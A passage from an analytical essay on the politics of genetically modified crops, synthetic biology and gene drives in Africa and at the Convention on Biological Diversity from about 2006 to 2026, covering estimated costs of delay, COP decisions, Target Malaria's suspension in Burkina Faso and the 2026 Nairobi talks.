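None of these explanations covers every case, but the order in which countries approved crops suggests which interests mattered most. Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, India, China and Mexico all approved cotton before any major food crop. Cotton fibre isn't eaten, local textile industries want it, and European rules don't require labels on clothes made from it. Governments were most cautious about the staple food, usually maize, because health fears, seed saving and national pride all weighed against approval, and the benefits went to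 farmers with little political influence. South Africa is the clear exception. Its large commercial farms wanted modified maize, and it had a working regulator before most of the campaigning began.

### What did delay cost?

If modified crops would have helped, each year without them did harm. *Foregone Benefits of Important Food Crop Improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), by Wesseler, Richard Smart, Jennifer Thomson and David Zilberman, is the most cited estimate of that harm. They treated approval as a choice between approving a crop now and waiting. Waiting has value if a release might do irreversible harm and regulators could learn more in the meantime, but it also means smaller harvests. They estimated how much food and income farmers and consumers would have gained, and then how many deaths from malnutrition the extra food would have prevented.

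By one set of estimates, Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives if it had adopted insect-resistant maize in 2006. Uganda could have saved an estimated 500 to 5,500 lives over a decade if farmers had been able to grow a banana resistant to black Sigatoka, a leaf disease, from 2007. Delaying Nigeria's cowpea by one year would cost an estimated 33 to 46 million dollars and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths.

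The ranges are wide because the number of deaths depends on several uncertain steps. The crop has to be ready on the assumed date, farmers have to adopt it and get the predicted yields, and the extra food has to reach people who are short of it. The last step is particularly doubtful. Cullet argued that people usually go hungry because they cannot afford food or lack land, and pointed out that the number of undernourished Indians rose in the 1990s while the country accumulated huge food surpluses.

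The estimate's dates are also optimistic. Ugandan scientists planted their first field trial of the modified banana only in 2007, the year in which the estimate assumes farmers were growing it. In 2006 Kenyan researchers were still testing insect-resistant maize, and the available types gave poor protection against one of the main African stem borers. By 2007 that insect had evolved resistance to the maize in South Africa. Clearer rules might plausibly have made the crops ready sooner, since few institutes will pay to finish a product they may never be allowed to release, but the estimate does not measure this effect.

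Critics in Kenya add that maize yields are low mainly because soils are degraded and farmers cannot afford enough fertiliser, even though good hybrid seed is on sale. These problems limit what a pest-resistant variety can achieve but do not cancel its benefit. ISAAA's *Study Highlights Benefits and Barriers to GM Crop Adoption in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) summarises a review of research from 2010 to 2025 on Nigeria, South Africa and Burkina Faso. The review found that insect-resistant crops can reduce pesticide use and costs and improve farm productivity.

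The income estimate for Nigerian cowpea is the most reliable of these figures because it needs no assumption about deaths and the crop was close to approval when Wesseler and his colleagues published. The estimates for Kenya and Uganda show that delay could have done serious harm, but not how much. Burkina Faso's experience suggests another reason to be cautious about such forecasts. A model built in 2007 from trial yields would have predicted a gain from modified cotton, and farmers did harvest more, but the model would probably have missed the short fibres that led the cotton companies to abandon the seed.

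## Synthetic biology and the call to halt gene drive releases, 2010 to 2018

### Getting synthetic biology onto the agenda

In May 2010 a team under the American biologist Craig Venter announced a living bacterium whose genome it had assembled by machine. A few hours later the scientific advisory body of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), meeting in Nairobi, urged governments to be cautious about releasing such organisms. *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (Leahy, 2010) reported that the Philippine delegate went further, asking that there be no field release of "synthetic life, cell or genome" until scientists had assessed the consequences in an open process that included indigenous communities. A delegate from Malawi was worried about the effects on Africa.

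The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft recommendation put the Philippine wording in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. ETC Group, which had campaigned against sterile seeds, nonetheless announced a de facto moratorium. At the COP in Nagoya that October, the parties left out the demand for no release before assessment and only urged governments to apply the precautionary approach to field releases, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18–29 October 2010* (2010).

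The parties also declined to add any "new and emerging issues" to the CBD's agenda. A topic gets that status if it meets criteria the COP set in 2008, and campaigners wanted it for synthetic biology because it would oblige governments to deal with the subject. In 2011 several groups formally proposed the listing, arguing that rules were missing or inadequate, and asked for a ban on releases and commercial approvals until governments had examined the risks. Keiper and Atanassova (2020) report in *Regulation of Synthetic Biology* that the COP asked for evidence in 2012, that the advisory body concluded in 2014 it did not have enough to decide, and that the COP then set up an expert group and an online forum anyway. Keiper and Atanassova, who work for the chemical company BASF, complain that the parties built a large programme of work on a topic they had never agreed to list. The delay did not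 hurt those who wanted stricter rules, since they got the programme without the listing.

The COP of October 2014, in Pyeongchang, South Korea, was the first to adopt detailed conditions on synthetic biology. *CBD Parties urged to regulate synthetic biology* (2014), an account from the campaign site SynBioWatch that Third World Network circulated, names Malaysia, Bolivia, the Philippines, Saint Lucia, Antigua, Ethiopia, Timor-Leste and Egypt as the prominent supporters of strict language. Many delegates reportedly had instructions to seek a complete moratorium on releases. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom led the opposition. The campaigners described these five as wealthy countries, although Brazil is one of the largest developing countries.

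Companies were starting to sell a vanilla flavouring made by modified yeast and oils made by modified algae. Delegates feared that these products could replace crops that tropical countries export, and that modified algae would escape into waterways.

In decision XII/24, the COP urged parties to have effective systems for regulating releases and to approve field trials "only after appropriate risk assessments have been carried out". It also asked them to assess effects on biodiversity and to address food security and socio-economic matters "as appropriate", according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *New and emerging issues*. The COP only urged parties to regulate, and it left the choice of risk assessment to national, regional or international rules, though campaigners announced that 194 countries had agreed to regulate synthetic biology and that the UN was "laying down the law".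 Still, the decision covered a whole field of technology before most of its products existed, and African countries were on the side that asked for it.

### How a gene drive works

Gene drives were largely theoretical at the time of the Pyeongchang meeting. Over the next two years, researchers built them in yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. The researchers used CRISPR–Cas9, a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA.

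Most animals have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random, so a modified gene on only one copy reaches about half of the offspring. To build a drive, researchers insert the genes for the enzyme and its guide at the exact place the guide targets. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the enzyme cuts the chromosome from the other parent at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, including the drive. This happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so nearly all eggs and sperm carry the drive.

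In a population of stable size, each insect has on average two offspring that survive to breed. An insect with one copy of an ordinary modified gene passes it to one of them on average, so the number of carriers stays the same. A gene drive inherited by 95 per cent of offspring passes to an average of 1.9, so the number of carriers nearly doubles each generation while the drive is rare.

The growth slows once carriers start mating with each other. Let *q* be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in the population. With random mating, a share *q*² of insects have two drive copies and always pass the drive on, while a share 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one copy and pass it on 95 per cent of the time. The drive's share in the next generation is *q*² + 0.95 × 2*q*(1 − *q*). Replacing 0.95 with the ordinary 0.5 gives *q* again, so an ordinary gene's share does not change. The table starts with the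 modified gene at 1 per cent of all copies.

| Generation | Ordinary modified gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

A mosquito generation takes only a few weeks in warm, wet weather, so ten could fit into a year. The calculation assumes that the drive does not harm its carriers, that all the insects in the area mix freely, and that none become resistant. Real spread would be slower, and resistance is probably the biggest problem. Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends without copying the drive, which can change the DNA so that the enzyme no longer recognises it. Insects with this change are immune to the drive, and if the drive is harmful they out-breed the others. Eva Sirinathsinghji, a biosafety researcher critical of the technology, pointed out in 2018 that resistance had appeared very quickly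 in the first gene drive mosquitoes.

A drive can even spread a trait that destroys the population. Andrea Crisanti's team at Imperial College London worked on mutations that make female mosquitoes infertile. Males can still breed, and so can females with one copy, so the mutation can spread. Once it is common, many females inherit two copies and lay no viable eggs, and the population falls, ideally to a level too low to transmit malaria.

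A government that regrets approving a genetically modified maize can stop seed sales and let the crop decline, though some modified genes may remain in local varieties. Ending releases of a gene drive does not stop its spread, because the insects already released pass it on. Researchers could try to overwrite it with another drive, but that would be another release with the same uncertainties.

The drive would also cross borders. Research that appeared during the Sharm el-Sheikh conference in November 2018 suggested that high winds may regularly carry malaria mosquitoes long distances across Africa. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country that learns of such an unintended movement has to notify and consult its neighbours, but they have no right to refuse. The Protocol's main protection, the importer's right to be asked first, applies only to deliberate shipments.

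Gene drives need a different kind of precautionary rule because they can spread across borders. Egziabher's generation of negotiators wanted each importing country to have the right to refuse a modified crop, which it could do whatever its neighbours chose. A country can refuse a gene drive effectively only if its neighbours don't release it either.

### Target Malaria

Crisanti's work was part of Target Malaria, a research project that aimed to reduce the number of malaria-carrying *Anopheles* mosquitoes in Africa and was working towards releases in Burkina Faso, Mali and Uganda. Its core funding came from the Gates Foundation and the Open Philanthropy Project Fund, both American. The Wellcome Trust, the European Commission and Uganda's health ministry also contributed, according to Saez (2018), in *Gene Editing*. The project put malaria deaths in 2015 at 438,000, about 70 per cent of them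 children under five.

The project was furthest along in Burkina Faso, where its first step was to release up to 10,000 modified male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. These males were sterile and carried no gene drive, so the modification would disappear with them. The release could show how modified mosquitoes behaved in the field and how villagers and regulators handled a release, but not whether a drive would spread safely. In 2016 the researchers hoped to start field trials of gene drives in Africa as early as 2024.

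Opponents often treated the two steps as one. A campaign article from the 2018 conference, reposted in ETC Group's *Convention on Biodiversity* (2018), warned of gene drive releases "in the coming months", though any release was years away. Opponents had a better argument about consent. At an event in Sharm el-Sheikh, they showed video testimony from residents of Bana who said they knew little about the technology. Target Malaria maintained that it had consulted the villages. A few interviews chosen by campaigners cannot settle how well it did so, but they make it hard to assume that everyone affected understood the plan. Burkina Faso suspended the whole project in 2025.

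### From Cancún to Sharm el-Sheikh

More than 170 campaign groups called for a global moratorium on gene drives at the COP in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016. They wanted to freeze field trials and some laboratory work, because insects that escaped from a laboratory might spread a drive. Some governments supported them, but the COP did not adopt a moratorium. In decision XIII/17 the parties reaffirmed the 2014 conditions and noted that these "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives", according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*.

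Crisanti told reporters that he was relieved, since a moratorium would have scared away funders and made field tests harder. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a freeze would have stopped the research needed to judge the risks, for example on drives designed to stay within one area. That is a good reason not to freeze laboratory work, but a weaker reason not to freeze open releases, which cannot be undone if the research turns out badly. Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive researcher at the same institute, opposed the moratorium but wanted a compulsory public register of experiments. He said the COP had done nothing ruinous but nothing productive either.

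The campaigners also lost on risk assessment in Cancún. In ETC Group's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016), Ricarda Steinbrecher of the Federation of German Scientists protested that the parties had blocked new guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives and closed the expert group that could have written it. Governments were therefore asked to assess the risks without an agreed method for doing so.

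By 2018 the campaigners had narrowed their demand. ETC Group's *Synthetic Biology, Genome Editing and Gene Drives*, a briefing for delegates, asked for strict standards for contained laboratory work and measures to prevent release. The draft that the CBD's advisory body had prepared for the COP in Sharm el-Sheikh contained two possible wordings in brackets. Both began by calling on governments to apply a precautionary approach, given the uncertainties about gene drives.

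| | "with regard to" release | "and refrain from" release |
|---|---|---|
| What it asked of a government | Be cautious, and decide on each release | Do not release gene drive organisms |
| Countries | African Group, Argentina, Canada and New Zealand opposed "refrain from"; Brazil preferred flexible rules | Bolivia, Egypt, El Salvador, Grenada and Madagascar supported a halt |

No single record lists all these positions. Saez, relying on unnamed sources, listed the African Group, Argentina, Canada and New Zealand as opponents of a moratorium and Madagascar as one of its supporters. ETC Group recorded the statements of Bolivia, Egypt, El Salvador and Grenada in the opening debate on 18 November. The European Union and Switzerland took a position between support and opposition.

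In that debate South Africa led the African Group in rejecting the "refrain from" wording, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *African nations push back against proposed UN ban on gene drives*. Nigeria also spoke for the group on synthetic biology and gene drives during the conference. Genetic Literacy Project warned that "refrain from" would effectively ban releases in more than 190 countries. The wording would have sent a strong political signal, but like the halt on sterile seeds, it would have carried no penalty.

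The EU proposed that governments refrain from releases unless they had carried out a risk assessment and put relevant measures in place, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–28 November 2018* (2018). The main indigenous peoples' forum at the talks and the peasant movement La Via Campesina asked for a full moratorium. Imperial College London and a lobby of public-sector researchers replied that bans could seriously hamper research. More than 100 scientists, most of them involved in gene drive work, had signed an open letter against a moratorium, arguing that malaria was rising again after decades of progress.

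The talks then moved into closed groups. By 21 November Bolivia was reportedly the only country still holding out for a full moratorium, and the argument was now about whether governments would need the consent of indigenous peoples before a release on their land. Because decisions required consensus, the African Group or Canada could block a new halt by objecting. In the 2006 dispute over sterile seeds, the same rule had protected a halt that was already in place.

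### Decision 14/19 and why both sides claimed success

The COP adopted decision 14/19 on 29 November 2018. In paragraph 11 it called on all governments, including those outside the CBD, to apply a precautionary approach and to "only consider" introducing gene drive organisms into the environment under certain conditions. The paragraph expressly covers experimental releases. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* gives the conditions:

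- a "scientifically sound case-by-case" assessment of the risks is complete;
- there are measures, as appropriate, "to avoid or minimize potential adverse effects";
- "where appropriate", the consent, or the "approval and involvement", of indigenous peoples and local communities that a release might affect is "sought or obtained", subject to national law and circumstances.

The text's structure is very close to the EU's compromise, since allowing a release only if conditions are met has the same effect as requiring governments to refrain unless they are met. But the text dropped the word "refrain", and with it the suggestion that gene drives were off limits for now. It also lets each government decide whether a risk measure or a community's consent is appropriate. Since consent may be "sought or obtained", a government that asked and was refused could claim to have complied.

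The campaigners at ETC Group argued in *United Nations Hits the Brakes on Gene Drives* (2018) that the decision required governments to seek the approval of potentially affected communities before any release. They reasoned that if winds carry mosquitoes across the continent, the affected communities might be spread over most of Africa, and no project could realistically ask them all. That reading gives the consent clause far more force than its wording supports. Their point about delay was stronger. In Sharm el-Sheikh, the parties to the Cartagena Protocol set up a new expert group on risk assessment for gene drives and postponed the question of guidance to their next meeting, so a cautious regulator might well wait for the result.

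People who wanted research to continue could read the same text as permission. *No restrictive language on gene drives* (2018), a post on the American environmental law blog Legal Planet, gave that reading in its title. Target Malaria was already planning to proceed in steps, beginning with sterile males, and nothing in the decision required it to stop. La Via Campesina apparently also found the text permissive, since it complained that the UN should have adopted a clear moratorium. An experienced delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that "the moratorium proposal was too radical to fly."

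Others stressed the decision's footnotes. A representative of Third World Network told Intellectual Property Watch (2018) that the reference to a precautionary approach leads back to the 2016 decision, and through it to those of 2014 and 2012. Governments had therefore also reaffirmed the earlier request to regulate releases effectively and assess risks before any field trial. This matters to a lawyer in a country that wants to be strict, but the earlier texts would do little to stop a government that wants to go ahead, since they too mostly ask for risk assessment.

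On paper, the 2018 decision is stricter than the 2016 one because it deals specifically with gene drives and mentions consent. It is weaker than the 2000 text on sterile seeds, which covered the whole technology. The difference is mainly the phrase "case-by-case", which developing countries had kept out of the sterile-seed text in 2006 but the African Group accepted in 2018.

### Why the African Group changed its position

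In 2014, campaigners still counted African countries, particularly Ethiopia and Egypt, among those seeking strict rules on synthetic biology. The change therefore happened within about four years, too quickly for a general shift in African attitudes to technology to explain it convincingly.

The most obvious reason is malaria. Africa has by far the most malaria deaths, and a gene drive might prevent many of them. The governments that wanted a halt mostly had less at stake. Egypt, El Salvador and Grenada had virtually no malaria of their own, and Bolivia had far less than West Africa. Madagascar is an exception, since it supported a halt even though malaria kills many people there. It also bans genetically modified crops and grows much of the world's vanilla, which gave it an unusual reason to distrust synthetic biology, though there is no record of whether this influenced its delegates. South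 Africa is also an exception, since it led the opposition to a halt but has malaria only in some districts near its north-eastern border.

The African Group's position on genome editing also shows that malaria was not its only concern. Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place in the genome, and researchers use it mostly on crops, laboratory organisms and medicines. In Sharm el-Sheikh, Bolivia, Egypt, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela wanted the CBD to monitor it. The African Group wanted to delete the reference to it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Ecuador, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay and Peru. The African Group argued that genome editing could serve social and economic development. Expected benefit to Africa therefore explains the group's positions better than malaria alone does. It also fits the objections that delegates from the South raised in 2014 to laboratory products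 that would compete with their exports.

African Union policy had moved in the same direction. In 2001 ministers of its predecessor had endorsed the strict African Model Law on biosafety. In June 2018 the AU's development agency published a report by a high-level panel on emerging technologies. The panel found that gene drives offered "realistic options for effective disease control". It recommended moving from the laboratory to the field in steps, with risk assessment and monitoring throughout, and warned that ownership of the patents needed attention. The text the group accepted in November takes much the same approach. The report gave African delegations a common position five months before the conference, which probably made it easier for them to agree. It does not explain why the AU had come to favour the technology.

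It also mattered who spoke for the group. In 1999 it was Egziabher, whose government wanted tight controls. In 2018 South Africa, the continent's largest grower of modified crops, took the lead on gene drives, and Nigeria, which approved its modified cowpea the following year, also spoke. Countries can share a common position and still disagree a good deal. Egypt and Madagascar openly departed from the African position, and ETC Group reported that some other African delegates were privately unhappy with it. ETC Group also reported that Tanzania ordered a stop to all its field trials of modified crops during the same fortnight.

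Campaigners blamed the African Group's position on funders' influence. Mariam Mayet, who directs the African Centre for Biodiversity, accused African governments of having "fallen from grace" in deference to the Gates Foundation, which she said was giving millions to governments and scientists across the continent. She claimed that the African Group now "slavishly replicates the position of the industry". According to ETC Group, some delegates admitted in private that they opposed gene drives but did not question the AU's position for fear of upsetting Target Malaria's funders.

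The funding came largely from outside Africa. It paid for the project that would have been the first to use the technology, and it probably helped make gene drives look like a serious option to African officials. But the claim that it dictated the African Group's vote rests on rumours and anonymous remarks reported by organisations that wanted a halt, and the group's other positions count against it. At the same conference the group insisted that companies and researchers share the benefits of using genetic sequence data, which Switzerland and Japan resisted. It also pressed governments to consider compensation for damage to biodiversity and supported new guidance on synthetic biology. A delegation repeating industry's wishes would probably not have taken these positions. The evidence fits influence better than control, with funders helping to create an African interest in gene drives that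 governments then defended.

African civil society groups objected to the technology as well as the money. On 19 November, 36 organisations issued a statement, which appears in the African Centre for Biodiversity's *Do Not Betray Africa On SynBio And Gene Drives*. The signatories included the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, farmers' federations from West and Central Africa, church groups, and many organisations from Nigeria, one of the two countries whose delegations they refused to accept as spokesmen. They recalled that African delegates had once defended the continent against sterile seeds. They refused to be "lab-rats" for Target Malaria, and called gene drives a deliberately invasive technology that could wipe out whole species.

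Some of their allies questioned whether gene drives would work against malaria. Sirinathsinghji warned that if mosquito numbers fell only for a time, people could lose their partial immunity and suffer more when the insects came back. She said this had happened after pesticide campaigns in West Africa in the 1950s and 1960s. Others pointed out that Paraguay and Sri Lanka had eliminated malaria with existing methods. Alfred Oteng-Yeboah, a biologist who advises Ghana's government, asked whether countries had exhausted other ways of controlling mosquitoes before turning to gene drives. Supporters could answer that existing methods were no longer reducing malaria in much of Africa, and that countries could still distribute bed nets while research on gene drives continued.

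The signatories also argued that most African countries had no experience of regulating even first-generation modified crops, let alone gene drives. African governments had made the same argument for a strict protocol in the 1990s. In decision 14/19 the parties recognised that developing countries with limited experience or resources may struggle to assess synthetic biology. But case-by-case assessment leaves that task to each national regulator, and a mistake by one of them could affect every country the mosquitoes reach.

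## Gene drives, synthetic biology and AI-designed organisms, 2019 to 2026

### Horizon scanning and the 2022 decision

In Decision 14/19 of 2018, which also dealt with gene drives, the parties agreed that they needed "broad and regular" horizon scanning of synthetic biology. This became one of their main disputes over the next eight years. Horizon scanning means looking for new techniques before anyone applies to release the products. Experts gather information, judge which developments might help or harm biodiversity, and report to governments.

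Countries without research agencies have the most to gain from early reports on new organisms. Under the Cartagena Protocol, their officials may have 270 days to decide on an organism they have never heard of, and an early report could give them years to consider it. Exporting countries have less to gain, because they already know what their companies are working on and a critical report could make the products harder to sell abroad.

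A new expert group began studying the risks of synthetic biology in 2019, but governments disagreed on how strictly to control gene drives, according to *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The pandemic then delayed the next COP. In Montreal in December 2022, the parties set up the horizon-scanning process in decision 15/31, with a multidisciplinary expert group to support it.

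At the same conference, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030, including one on biotechnology. The European Union wanted that target to cover all biotechnology and to name gene editing and synthetic biology. Supporters included Mexico, Egypt and Belarus, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Nations agree on a compromise for biodiversity* (2023). In 2018, Mexico and Egypt had also wanted the CBD to monitor genome editing. The adopted target calls for biosafety measures and the sharing of biotechnology's benefits, but does not name any technique.

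The expert group chose five topics for its first round:

- the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning in synthetic biology;
- gene drives against disease-carrying animals and invasive species;
- self-limiting insects, whose modification dies out after release;
- self-spreading vaccines, in which a modified virus passes from one wild animal to the next and immunises them;
- the unequal participation of developing countries in the field.

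The group recommended precautionary measures on several of these and asked for more detailed assessments. Governments had to decide at the next COP whether to act on its advice and whether to run a second round.

### The 2024 decision in Cali

When the COP met in Cali, Colombia, in October 2024, some governments wanted to end the process after a single round. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *COP16*, an account for the campaign organisation Third World Network, describe these governments, without naming them, as mostly countries that grow and export living modified organisms (LMOs). The description fits Argentina, which proposed ending the expert work two years later, but not most African countries.

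The opponents argued that governments already assess the risks of LMOs under the Cartagena Protocol. Some wanted any future process to consider only the benefits of synthetic biology. Supporters replied that the Protocol's risk assessments leave out, among other things, whether a product works, whether it suits the country, and whose livelihood it might ruin. Some products, such as the vanilla flavouring from modified yeast, fall outside the Protocol but could harm farmers. The opponents' objection about duplication is therefore fair for a modified crop that a national regulator will examine anyway, but much weaker for effects on trade and livelihoods.

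Developing countries disagreed with one another in Cali. Many wanted money and training, both to do synthetic biology and to regulate it. Some put innovation first, while others wanted the parties to study potential harms as closely as potential benefits.

Decision 16/21 of the Convention on Biological Diversity favoured those who wanted capacity-building. Its preamble repeats the precautionary approach, and its first paragraph emphasises "the urgent need for capacity-building and development", in particular for developing countries. The parties ordered an action plan on training, technology transfer and knowledge sharing. They did not explicitly continue horizon scanning, and they dropped the detailed assessments that the experts had recommended. A smaller expert group was to advise on the action plan and identify the benefits and the positive and negative impacts of synthetic biology.

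Sirinathsinghji and Lim called the result disappointingly hollow. Target Malaria called it positive and expected the plan to help countries develop and use the technology. The consensus rule helps explain the outcome, because a few objectors were enough to stop another round of horizon scanning, while both cautious and enthusiastic governments could accept an offer of training.

### Guidance on assessing gene drives

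In Cali the parties to the Cartagena Protocol also considered voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with gene drives, which they had postponed in 2018. The African Group had supported new guidance on synthetic biology in 2018 to help regulators, but opposed a halt to releases because it would limit what regulators could approve.

The guidance builds on the method in Annex III of the Protocol. An assessor identifies how an organism might cause harm, estimates how likely and how serious that harm would be, and then decides whether the overall risk is acceptable or manageable. For modified maize, field trials can supply much of the evidence. A gene drive mosquito is harder to assess because an open field trial could start the spread that the assessor wants to predict. Assessors therefore have to rely heavily on cage experiments and computer models.

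Both sides had reasons to want the guidance, since a cautious regulator could use it to demand evidence and developers could use it to show that they had supplied enough. According to Target Malaria, the CBD's secretariat would help countries apply it, with an emphasis on capacity-building. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a level of risk above which a release must not happen.

### Burkina Faso stops Target Malaria

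Target Malaria had meanwhile begun field releases. In July 2019 it released about 6,400 sterile males in Bana, Burkina Faso, as planned. In August 2025 it released a second strain in another village. Males of this strain make an enzyme that damages the X chromosome while their sperm develop. A mosquito needs an X chromosome from each parent to be female, so nearly all their offspring are male, and males do not bite. The strain had no gene drive, so only about half of the sons inherited the modification, and it was expected to fade from the population.

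Less than two weeks later, on 22 August, the research ministry suspended all the project's activities in the country. The authorities had sealed the buildings where the mosquitoes were kept and planned to destroy the samples. Samuel Paré, a ministry official, called the technology highly controversial, said it raised ethical problems, and argued that the country should prioritise safe alternatives. His reasons were precautionary, and he did not point to any harm the mosquitoes had done.

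The project replied that it had followed national law and was willing to cooperate. Burkina Faso's own regulators had approved the release, so the government was overriding its regulatory system, much as Kenya's cabinet had done when it banned modified food in 2012. Politics probably played a part too. The military rulers who took power in 2022 were suspicious of foreign-funded organisations such as this one, and local campaigners had opposed the project for years.

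Burkina Faso's decision weakens the case that malaria explains African positions on gene drives. Malaria kills thousands of children there every year, yet the government stopped Target Malaria's project, which promised a new way to fight the disease. The halt was still consistent with the African Group's 2018 position that each government should decide for itself. It also had a larger practical effect than any COP decision on gene drives, because it closed a working programme. Target Malaria continued its research in other countries, including Uganda.

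### The IUCN votes against a moratorium

Two months later, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) took up the argument. Its members include governments, public agencies, conservation groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. In 2016 they had asked IUCN's staff and expert commissions not to support gene drive research until the organisation had assessed the implications. At the IUCN congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, the members adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favours a precautionary approach and case-by-case decisions, and neither promotes the technology nor rules it out.

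The members narrowly rejected a separate motion for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. They disagreed mainly about species that existing methods may not save. In Hawaii, for example, introduced mosquitoes spread a form of malaria that kills native birds, and conservationists have few ways to remove the mosquitoes from remote forests. Supporters of a moratorium feared that engineered genes would spread through wild populations and could not be recalled. Both sides can appeal to precaution, because extinction during a moratorium would also be irreversible.

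IUCN members vote in two houses, one for governments and their agencies and the other for non-governmental and indigenous organisations, and a motion needs a majority in each. The motion in Abu Dhabi failed even though this rule is much easier to meet than the CBD's requirement of consensus, so that requirement cannot be the only reason governments have never agreed to a halt on gene drives. The result is weaker evidence about developing countries as a group, because rich and poor governments vote in the same house.

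IUCN policies guide conservation organisations that might run or fund such projects, though they do not bind governments. The draft that CBD negotiators prepared in 2026 lists the IUCN policy among the documents that countries may consider when planning work on synthetic biology.

### The split in Nairobi

The expert group that governments had set up in Cali met in Montreal in May 2026. Its members were unclear about which applications counted as synthetic biology, according to the meeting report (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). They listed current and potential benefits, but some members disputed even the short list of current ones. They also proposed five areas for further work: AI and computational biology, cleaning up pollution and saving water, artificial cells and synthetic genomes, uses in conservation, and engineering microbial communities.

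Governments discussed the report in Nairobi at the meeting of the CBD's scientific advisory body from 27 July to 1 August. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, give the fullest account of countries' positions. The African Group called for the action plan to build capacity in the region, with money to carry it out, and for a fair share of the benefits. India also raised benefit-sharing. The Pacific island states wanted robust assessment, a precautionary approach, the consent of affected communities, and funds for developing countries. India, Egypt and Costa Rica also asked for precaution, and Egypt and Costa Rica wanted horizon scanning to continue.

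The sharpest disagreement was over whether to create another expert group. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania explicitly supported one in the talks. Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, Morocco and Peru backed it in written statements, as did the EU, Japan and Switzerland. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it. Panama said the group would be neither useful nor a responsible use of resources, and Argentina did not want new obligations or tasks. Australia and New Zealand proposed in writing to end the process.

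A country's policy on modified crops was a poor guide to its position:

| Country | Policy on modified crops at home | Position in 2018 | New expert group in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Largest grower in Africa | Led African opposition to "refrain from" release | Supported |
| Zimbabwe | Bans imports and cultivation | Member of the African Group | Opposed |
| Peru | Moratorium until 2035 | Wanted no reference to genome editing | Supported |
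| Mexico | Allows cotton, bans planting maize | Wanted genome editing monitored | Supported |
| Argentina | Major grower and exporter | Opposed "refrain from" release | Opposed |

South Africa's two positions are easy to reconcile. An expert group gives advice, while a halt takes the decision away from national regulators, so a country with a working regulator can support the group and oppose the halt. Tanzania, whose scientists work with Imperial College London on gene drive mosquitoes in the laboratory, may have reasoned the same way. Zimbabwe's opposition is harder to explain, and Sirinathsinghji and Lim give no reason for it. Zimbabwe already refuses modified crops and may see little use for an international panel, but this is a guess.

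The African Group's statement covered only capacity, money and benefits, on which its members could easily agree. The Group would have struggled to form a common position on the expert group, because South Africa and Tanzania disagreed with Zimbabwe about it.

Outside organisations disagreed about what the action plan should be for. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) asked governments to focus it on assessing and regulating synthetic biology, especially in developing countries. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) argued that governments needed the capacity "to research, develop and benefit from these technologies", rather than more assessments or horizon scanning. Down To Earth described the worry behind both demands, that poorer countries could bear the risks without sharing the benefits because a few rich countries and companies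 hold most of the advanced research and patents.

A smaller negotiating group, with co-chairs from Italy and Namibia, spent three sessions on the action plan and one on the draft decision. From the start, one developing country wanted to block the plan. Other delegates strengthened the parts on assessment and removed some passages on scaling up commercial use. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* emphasised instead how often delegates defended case-by-case, science-based assessment.

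In the draft that the Convention on Biological Diversity sent to the COP, square brackets mark text that delegates had not agreed. Training, scholarships, laboratories and voluntary cuts in licence fees for developing countries were mostly free of brackets. The sections on regulation and on sharing benefits were entirely in brackets, as were the main references to horizon scanning. Some of the brackets may reflect a lack of time, since negotiators did not discuss the whole plan, but they also suggest that governments found it easier to agree on access to the technology than on oversight of it.

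The parties disagreed even about precaution. One bracketed paragraph offered a choice between "reminding" and "urging" countries to take a precautionary approach, and some delegates wanted to add "and science-based". The plan's guiding principles already included precaution, alongside a case-by-case approach, without brackets. The parties could therefore accept precaution more readily as a principle for a voluntary plan than as an appeal covering all research and releases.

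### How AI became a biodiversity issue

"Artificial intelligence and computational biology" was one of the topics proposed for the new expert group. Scientists use AI models to predict the shape of proteins, suggest changes to genes, and increasingly write new genetic sequences. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

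Computer design does not by itself exempt such a virus from the CBD's rules. The Cartagena Protocol covers any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, expressly including viruses. If a new genome produced by modern biotechnology crosses a border inside a living organism, the Protocol applies as usual, including its exemption for contained use.

Campaigners are more worried about the stage before an organism exists. ETC Group and its allies have argued since 2024 that AI design tools could weaken the CBD's oversight.

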